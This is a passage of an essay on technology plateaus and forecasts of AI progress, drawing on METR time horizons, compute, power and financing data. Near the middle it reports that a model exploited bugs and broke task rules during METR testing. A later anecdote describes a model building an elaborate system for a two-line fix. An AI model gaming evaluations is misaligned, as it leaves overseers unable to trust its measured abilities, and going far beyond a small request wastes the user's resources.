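Sood, James and colleagues (2012) later tested this idea on more data in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, batteries, screens and printers, for a total of 804 technology-years. They held back the last five years of each series and compared how well different models predicted them. The table converts the models' median errors from a logarithmic scale.

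| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Steps separated by waits | 22% |
| No change at all | 27% |
| Best of three S-curves | 31% |
| Steady exponential growth | 57% |

The step model won only narrowly. The forecast of no change did well because many technologies stay the same for five years. For the filament bulb, Sood and colleagues estimated an average wait of almost 20 years between steps. They also found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps, with longer waits. This may be because the competitors divided the available money and researchers, but the study had no data on research spending.

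The choice of metric affected the results for printers. Sood and colleagues measured them by dots per square inch, and by that measure inkjets improved fourth-fastest of the 25 technologies, with a step about every two years. That measure leaves out paper jams, which home users wanted to see reduced.

### Why some fields improve faster than others

Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields of technology. The rates average 19% a year, but this is misleading because a few very fast fields raise the average. More than 60% of fields improved by less than 12.5% a year, and 134 improved by less than 5%. The 20 fastest all involve software, while the 20 slowest are mostly simple mechanical things such as handles, clothes hangers and hammocks.

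Fewer than 90 of the fields have written descriptions, and none of those covers zippers. The two closest fields are clips, hooks and straps for household items, and tools that drive fasteners such as nails and staples. Both improved by an estimated 3.2% a year, close to the 2.6% annual fall in zipper prices.

Printing improved much faster, by an estimated 24% a year for the field that includes inkjets and 23% for printing with toner. The speed of home printers rose by only 3.5% a year, but their price and resolution improved much more. Compared with the first DeskJet of 1988, today's basic model is 3.75 times as fast, costs a thirtieth as much after inflation and can put 16 times as many dots on a page. Multiplying these gives an 1,800-fold improvement, or 22% a year. This overstates the improvement, since a printer doesn't reach its top speed at its highest resolution. Without the extra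 dots, which are mostly too small to see, the rate is 13%. So printers can improve quickly by this kind of measure while their owners notice very little.

Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. They conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a field. If so, money may do less than the investment rule suggests. But a field can have thousands of patents while nobody funds its next generation, so the result is weak evidence about whether money could end a particular stall. Their method also can't show what makes a field improve quickly. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, warns against reading its patent measures as causes of faster progress.

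One possible cause is how strongly the parts of a design depend on each other. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied this with a mathematical model. It is a theory, not a survey of real products. An inventor picks one part of a product at random and redesigns it together with every part it affects. Each of these parts gets a new, random cost. The inventor keeps the new versions only if their combined cost is lower, and then tries again. After many attempts, the product's cost follows

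**cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γ × d))**

Here d is the number of parts that each redesign affects, including the redesigned part, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table uses γ = 1.

| Parts affected (d) | Fall in cost when total attempts double | Increase in attempts needed to cut cost by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times |
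| 4 | 16% | 10,000 times |

If some parts affect many more parts than others do, one of them can become a bottleneck. Because it rarely improves, it comes to make up most of the product's cost. That cost then stays flat for long periods between sudden drops.

The model contains no physical limit, so the cost can always fall further. But suppose the product has a single part and its cost has already fallen by 90%. Only one attempt in ten now succeeds, and each success saves a tenth as much as it would have at the start, so an average attempt saves only a hundredth as much. If attempts don't get cheaper, a sensible firm will eventually stop making them. The essay *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* makes the same argument about everyday objects like cups, where looking for a better design is no longer worthwhile.

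Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the idea on real technologies. They chose six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often appear in patents when a change to one part causes trouble elsewhere. Then they counted these words in patents from 27 fields. Fields whose patents used the words less improved faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word counts account for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Counting words is a crude way to measure how much a technology's parts interact, but it is hard to do better for so many fields.

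Complexity can't be the whole explanation. Clothes hangers have very few parts, yet they are among the slowest-improving fields in Singh and colleagues' data. A more likely reason is that a better hanger is worth almost nothing. The zipper also has few parts, but it fits the model better if the factory's sewing machines count as parts that depend on the tape.

### Price changes and breakthroughs

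In *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, John Wentworth distinguishes inventions that have to wait for prices to change from those that have to wait for a breakthrough. The printing press is his main example of the first kind. A 150-page book on parchment took the skins of 12 sheep, which cost far more than the writing, so a machine that made only the writing cheaper was hardly worth having. After Europe began making paper in quantity in the 1300s, writing became the main expense, and printing with movable type followed about a century later.

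The light bulb and the aeroplane needed a breakthrough. People had wanted electric light and powered flight for a long time, and many inventors had tried and failed. Once somebody succeeded, the inventions spread quickly. Wentworth suggests that an unused technology will probably stay unused unless a recent price change has made it profitable or the person marketing it has found something that others looked for and missed.

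In the investment rule, a price change alters V or C, while a breakthrough raises p. If prices are holding a technology back, more research on the old design may achieve little, and it is better to keep the design on file and check again when something it needs becomes cheap. Freeman's three-sided zipper spent about 40 years in a garage before 3D printing made its odd-shaped teeth affordable. If the technology needs a breakthrough, someone has to keep trying, so it makes sense to pay for many different attempts.

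Commenters on Wentworth's post raised good objections. Gutenberg also found a cheap way to cast durable metal type, which was a breakthrough in itself. Babbage's mechanical computer, which Wentworth says lacked paying customers, also needed thousands of gears more precise than anyone could make at the time. Prices also often fall because of breakthroughs elsewhere. Neural networks needed both cheaper computing and a better training method.

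Wentworth's distinction also leaves out s, the investor's share. For ink tanks, Epson had to change what it charged for, but it didn't need a breakthrough or a cheaper material. The 450 mm wafer might have needed a similar change. In such cases, a new contract may help more than research or waiting.

### Questions to ask about a "finished" technology

Performance data alone rarely show why a technology has stalled. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 specifications of electronic components from each specification's past record. When they added 20 facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers, the forecasts got slightly worse. Those facts didn't include prices or sales figures, which are necessary for applying the investment rule. The following questions help find the missing information.

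- What exactly has stopped improving? Clock speed stalled in 2004, but graphics processors kept getting faster at work that suits them.
- Would users pay for more of it? Printer owners can't see extra dots, but they would notice fewer paper jams.
- How much does the next step cost, and does each step bring less than the last? Doubling Concorde's speed would have saved less time than Concorde itself did.
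- Is the limit a law of nature or a judgment about what will sell? Intel now sells desktop processors that its president in 2004 would have thought too hot to ship.
- Who would pay for the next generation, and who would benefit? Toolmakers expected to lose money on 450 mm wafers even if the wafers worked.
- What else would have to change? A zipper without tape needs a new sewing machine in every factory that uses it.
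- When did somebody last make a serious attempt, and what has become cheaper since? Graphics processors became cheap long after most researchers had given up on neural networks.

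## Can the end of a trend be predicted from the trend?

A stall is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. When someone extrapolates a chart of AI progress, people often reply, correctly, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, since nothing can keep doubling forever. But Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that this doesn't help predict when the growth will slow. The trend could end next month or after another thousandfold increase.

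### How little an early sigmoid shows

The simplest sigmoid is the *logistic curve*. If N is the quantity that grows, its growth per year is

**r × N × (1 − N/K)**

Here K is the ceiling and r is the yearly growth rate while N is still small compared with K. Solving this gives N = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m))), where t is time and m is the time at which N reaches K/2.

Without the part in brackets, N would grow exponentially forever. The part in brackets reduces the growth rate only in proportion to the share of the ceiling that N has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 1% below its starting value, and at 10% it is 10% below.

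The table follows three invented quantities that start at 1. Without a ceiling, each would double every four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 | 84 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After a year, the curves with the highest and lowest ceilings differ by about 7%. After four years, the highest curve is 42 times the lowest. Three exact measurements would be enough to tell the curves apart, because a logistic curve has only three unknowns. But real measurements contain errors, and an error of 7% in the first year would make the lowest curve indistinguishable from the highest.

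Stuart Armstrong argued in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that a worse problem than noise is that growth doesn't have to slow in the way the logistic formula describes. He replaced the formula's N/K with other terms that also rise to 1 at the ceiling. Some slow growth early, some have little effect until late, and one has no effect until it suddenly switches on. The resulting curves start out almost the same and end up far apart. If whatever will stop the growth has no effect yet, forecasters can't detect it even with perfect early data.

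One of his examples is new products, whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If cautious buyers behave differently, early sales can't be used to predict how many of them will follow. Sometimes the ceiling is known from other facts. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more people than there are, even if nobody can say when it will slow.

### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

Alexander collected forecasts of plateaus that didn't happen. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook repeatedly showed new solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing at about the same rate. The agency calls its projections scenarios based on government policy, not forecasts, but they still did not match what happened. In 2015 solar panels supplied only about 1% of the world's electricity. If solar generation were following a logistic curve with a ceiling near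 total demand, its percentage growth rate would have fallen by only about 1% from its initial value by then.

The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. It kept projecting that declines would soon slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Birth rates must stop falling at some level. South Korea's may have stopped in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling in 2026.

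Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. Sood and colleagues got the opposite result in a five-year test, where a forecast of no change was much more accurate than one of steady exponential growth.

### The Wharton forecast for AI

Alexander's main example is a forecast based on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI and compares its success rate with the human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the time skilled people need for tasks that an AI should have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months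 since 2019.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged this trend by fitting a logistic curve to data on 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The fitted curve passed its inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its height at the turning point. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (released that August). If the fitted curve reached its turning point in June, at a height between these two values, its ceiling was between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

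Ge and colleagues also tried multiplying two logistic curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for *reasoning*, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. The product can look like one long exponential, as a series of S-curves can. In this version, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then levelled off, unless somebody made another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The researchers offered this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they accepted was also plausible.

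The single logistic curve had a technical weakness in that its shape depended largely on the last few models. The Wharton fit minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counted 81 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by 100%. METR's fit, by contrast, treats a 10% error as equally bad for short and long horizons. The Wharton data also stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in December and for GPT-5.2 five days before the date on the paper.

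The table shows METR's measurements. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from its older set of tasks. Those for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from a later set, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% horizon is the length of task that an AI is expected to complete four times out of five.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes |
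| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – |

METR published the result for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the Wharton paper. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 61 hours, so even its lower end was above the ceiling that the single logistic curve implied.

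The two-part forecast took longer to test. METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks the best models can complete was still doubling every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, with no sign of the plateau.

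### What METR's trend can and can't show

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ.

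Test scores can also plateau because the test has run out of hard tasks. METR's earlier set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable and later added longer tasks.

Cheating made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules of a task. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and above 270 hours if they counted as successes, but considered neither number reliable.

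Even with perfect measurements, equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no known scale measures AI ability itself, so the same models can seem to be improving rapidly on one measure and stalling on another.

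Progress also looks different in other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed tests useful. But they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Two ratings are too few to tell whether this improvement is exponential.

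### Extrapolations that overshot

People who extend trends have made large mistakes too. Gelsinger's 2001 forecast of clock speeds for 2010 was more than five times too high.

A more recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. One of its charts assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. A reply to tdo's post pointed out that the chart's line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best model in the table from that year reached 66 minutes, so the line was too high by a factor of almost four, although progress did speed up as the scenario predicted.

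Cotra, who works at METR, may have predicted too little progress and then too much. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and in March she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is above her first prediction and well below her second, although newer models have come out since.

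Extending METR's trend to ordinary office work can overshoot by much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The extended trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. The horizon for real work was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the trend was too high by factors of 133 and 177.

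Naam's comparison shows that a forecast can correctly predict how AI does on a test and still be badly wrong about how it does at real work. It doesn't show that METR's trend has stalled, because real work is messier than a test and because Naam, lacking direct measurements, had to convert a general score of AI ability into METR's hours.

### Lindy's law

If forecasters can't predict the end of a trend by fitting a curve to it, they need another starting point. Alexander suggests *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has.

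The reasoning starts from arriving at a random moment in a process. There is an even chance of arriving in the first half, and then the process has at least as long left as it has already lasted. More generally, if it has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

**(a / (a + x))^α**

with α = 1. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with exponent α. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago has a chance of 1 − 10/70, or 86%, of erupting within the next hour. One that last erupted 100,000 years ago has a chance of about one in a billion.

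Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median remaining life is seven years. The average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends would last an extremely long time.

The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years. These numbers depend heavily on the choice of start date and exponent.

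| Trend starts with | Age in 2026 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| The start of METR's data, 2019 | 7 years | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| The first reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The last row is a reasonable choice because Alexander's rule is about when a trend changes shape, and METR's trend changed shape when it sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Under the rule, a two-year-old trend has even odds of changing again within two years, though the change could be another acceleration.

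The exponent of 1 comes from assuming that the observer arrived at a random moment. But people are studying AI now because it has grown so fast and attracted so much money. If trends get the most attention shortly before they end, a higher exponent fits better.

Past technologies give another rough estimate. The 23 periods of progress that AI Impacts found lasted 20 years on average. If such periods end randomly at a constant rate, a trend of any age has about a 10% chance of ending within the next two years. That is in the same range as Alexander's 22%, but AI Impacts' series are not a fair sample of technologies, and few of them grew as fast as AI.

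Lindy's law also doesn't account for what keeps a trend going. If the time horizon grew tenfold a year for seven more years, it would go from 40 hours to 400 million hours, or about 200,000 years of full-time work. Cotra doubts that the measure means much even beyond a few weeks, because people split long projects into shorter pieces. Inputs can run out too. If the trend needed spending to triple every year, spending would have to grow about 2,200-fold over the same seven years, and we can't tell from the trend's age whether anyone could pay that much.

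Alexander can reply that he offers Lindy's law only to people who have no model of AI progress, and that anyone who argues from spending has one. He asks them to finish the calculation by estimating how fast data centres can grow and how quickly researchers are finding more efficient methods. This request is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to continue, since a 22% chance that it will end within two years is too large to ignore.

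Others reply that AI could make the trend less dependent on spending by doing more of the research itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, growth could be faster over the next few years than it was over the past seven.

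### When to trust the mechanism over the curve

Some forecasters knew about a limit and still extrapolated the trend. When Gelsinger forecast processors of at least 20 GHz, he had already warned about their heat. A forecaster who took that heat into account could have worked out that customers would not be able to cool a 20 GHz desktop chip. The 2012 target for 450 mm wafers fit the industry's pattern of moving to larger wafers about every ten years, but asking toolmakers whether they would earn their money back gave a better forecast.

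In both cases, the limit was stated in numbers. Arguments that only name a cause have been less reliable, even when the cause is real. Greenblatt saw good reasons to expect a jump in 2025, because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The jump could have brought an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

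*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argued that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it took up a large share. The post put growth at about tenfold a year. METR's November figure works out at the same rate, though the slowdown may still come in 2027.

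Forecasters should therefore rely on a mechanism over the curve when the mechanism lets them estimate the ceiling independently of the curve and the trend could reach that ceiling within the forecast period. Without such an estimate, extending the curve for another doubling or two is usually the better guess, with a wide margin for error.

The estimate of the ceiling can be rough if the trend is fast. When a metric grows tenfold a year, putting the ceiling ten times too high moves the predicted end of the trend by only a year. The airspeed record grew by 6.6% a year, so the same error would have moved its predicted end by 36 years. Analysts can estimate how much further the supply of chips, power and money can grow, though nobody can calculate the longest task that an AI could ever complete.

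## Which of these limits AI faces

By early December 2026 AI had not plateaued, even on tests that were easy for most people but had been very hard for AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. METR's time horizons also kept growing about tenfold a year.

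The ARC-AGI-3 score will soon stop rising because it cannot exceed 100%. Models have more room to improve at ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Under the investment rule, developers would stop funding better models if the physical inputs ran short, if users no longer valued the improvement, or if developers couldn't keep enough of the value to cover the cost. Governments could also stop them.

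### Power, chips, data and delay

Developers have improved AI largely by using more *compute*, the total arithmetic used to train a model. In 2024, when compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI studied whether this growth could continue until 2030. It examined four possible limits: power, chip production, data, and the delay as signals travel through the network and between chips. It concluded that the growth could probably continue, in which case a model in 2030 could use about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

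Power and chips were the tightest limits, according to The Decoder. The study estimated that by 2030 a developer could get 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) to train a model in one area, or 2 to 45 GW by spreading the work over several areas. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Chip production depended mainly on packaging and the supply of fast memory.

Of these limits, delay comes closest to a law of nature. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples, combine their results and adjust the model's weights. The next step can't begin until they finish. If each step takes at least two seconds, a 100-day training run has time for at most 4.3 million steps, however many chips the developer buys. Extra chips can process a larger batch in each step, but beyond some size a larger batch improves the model little more. These steps limit how much extra chips can speed up training, just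 as the sequential part of a program limits its speedup in Amdahl's law.

Later estimates of the power needed are high but not impossible to meet. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Epoch and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Most of that range is above the 2024 study's estimate of what one area could supply, so developers would probably have to train across several sites.

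Epoch AI also tracks the largest AI data centres. It measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Date | Largest AI data centre | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million |
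| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record doubled about every seven months up to May 2026. After Colossus 2, the planned sites imply a doubling about every ten months, with no new record for 15 months. Companies may still announce larger sites, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing has grown faster because the energy efficiency of new chips improves by about 40% a year.

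Construction time could also slow the growth. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Colossus 1 was built in 122 days, but the largest data centres usually take one to three years. It then expected Meta to complete Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. According to the newer data, Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If Meta keeps to that schedule, construction time has not yet slowed growth in the way Epoch expected.

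Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing capacity about fourfold that year.

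The three companies can't keep growing their compute this fast for long. If it grows fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, their share rises by 60% a year. Starting from 25% in 2025, they would be using all of the world's AI compute by 2028. Google, Meta and others will keep many of their own chips, so the three would have to slow down earlier unless chip production speeds up.

Data is harder to measure. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI would soon run out of useful text and then improve only slowly. In a reply to a comment, its author cited an Epoch estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year. Progress continued partly because developers began training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so models don't need new human text for everything they learn. But this works best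 in programming and mathematics, where AI has also improved fastest. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* still expects serious shortages of text for the training runs of 2028 to 2030.

### Less compute would slow AI, not stop it

AI could keep improving even if compute reached a limit, because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 14 months.

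Doubling every eight months means improving 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying this by the growth in compute gives the growth in *effective compute*. The last column of the table compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Pace compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 11 times | 100% |
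| 2.5 times | 7 times | 81% |
| None | 2.8 times | 43% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers also need compute for experiments to test new methods. Still, if developers could buy no more chips after 2028, AI would probably keep improving for years.

AI could also stop improving even if compute kept growing. Nobody knows how much effective compute a model would need to do every part of an employee's job, or whether current methods could ever produce such a model. Knowing the supply of power and chips doesn't settle either question.

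### What developers spend and earn

OpenAI and Anthropic take in tens of billions of dollars a year, but OpenAI's revenue recently stopped growing. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

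The table also includes OpenAI's operating loss, from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), and growth in compute spending, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the latest yearly rate | about $50bn | $68bn |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Compute spending per year | $50bn (planned for 2026) | almost $40bn (third-quarter rate) |
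| Growth in compute spending | 3 times a year | 4 times a year |
| Latest financing | struggling to raise $20bn | raised $81bn by going public in November |

Two months of flat revenue at one company, OpenAI, are poor evidence that demand for AI has peaked. Its revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. The company's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and customers could choose models from Anthropic and Google instead. The figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates annualized revenue. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports slower growth at Anthropic too.

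Neither company is about to run out of money. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, almost three times the cash it expects to burn in 2026. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price on 4 December. In August, Epoch used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the next limit on frontier compute.

Financing looks more fragile over several years. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of compute, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If it spread the payments over ten years, they would average $90 billion a year, which is more than its current annual revenue. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion a year in late 2028. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that all the largest cloud companies together were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI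 in 2026.

Those companies are also nearing the limits of what they can fund from their own operations. In June, Epoch projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to invest more, but only if lenders and shareholders believe the returns will be good enough.

A rough calculation shows when money could become the limit. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, investment must grow about 1.8-fold a year for new capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Investment would then rise from $700 billion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy much larger by then, growth in computing will probably slow before 2030.

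### AI gets cheaper very quickly

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

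Cheaper AI increases V in the investment rule because more uses become worthwhile. Axios reported that usage was growing faster than costs were falling, so total spending on compute kept rising and the industry still couldn't meet demand.

But falling prices also reduce s, the developer's share. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, usage has to almost triple every quarter to keep the developer's revenue from that level constant. YKK can sell the same basic zipper for decades, while an AI developer that stops improving its models can't charge much for them a year later. This pushes each developer to build the next model, even if developers as a group would earn more by slowing down.

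These prices may overstate how fast useful work is getting cheaper. One commenter pointed out that a company also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the output. Another argued that investors subsidise the prices by covering developers' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the tests on leading models stayed flat or rose. People who always want the best model may therefore not save anything.

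### When is a model good enough?

In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares AI with airliners, which stopped getting faster once more speed was no longer worth the cost. Training costs are growing about fivefold a year, and OpenAI's were roughly $10 billion, according to a leaked document. Raffel doubts that most users need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics for requests such as a taco recipe. He describes a programmer who asked Claude Fable to fix a small display fault in an app. The model built an elaborate system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines of code.

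Raffel suggests that developers put more effort into making good models smaller. Some models that run on home computers are already almost as useful for programming as the best models of late 2025.

The invented figures below show what fivefold growth in cost requires if the developer has an 80% chance of success.

| Model | V | s | Expected return | C | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation | $200bn | 10% | $16bn | $10bn | Yes |
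| Next, equally valuable | $200bn | 10% | $16bn | $50bn | No |
| Next, can do new kinds of work | $800bn | 10% | $64bn | $50bn | Yes |
| Next, with fewer rivals | $200bn | 35% | $56bn | $50bn | Yes |

If each model keeps costing five times as much as the last, better recipes won't be enough. Eventually each model will have to add about five times as much value as the one before, or its developer will have to keep more of that value. In *Beyond the Plateau*, Willems gives the example of particle colliders, where each new machine costs more and delivers less. Physicists could build a collider 100 km around, but they may never find anyone to pay for it.

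Further improvement could add more value in AI than in the zipper or the airliner. A perfect zipper would save its wearer a few seconds a day. An AI that met Epoch's standard for employees could do work that companies now pay people tens of thousands of dollars a year to do. AI also has many kinds of users, so if one group is satisfied, others may still pay for better models. And most customers can adopt a new model without buying any equipment, though they may have to change how they work.

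Raffel is probably right about many everyday uses. This affects financing because people with easy tasks will move to cheap models, leaving customers with hard tasks to pay for the most expensive training runs. The main evidence against an early plateau is that current models still fail at much valuable work. If the next few generations cost much more and still failed at that work, Raffel's comparison would look much stronger.

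### AI that speeds up its own research

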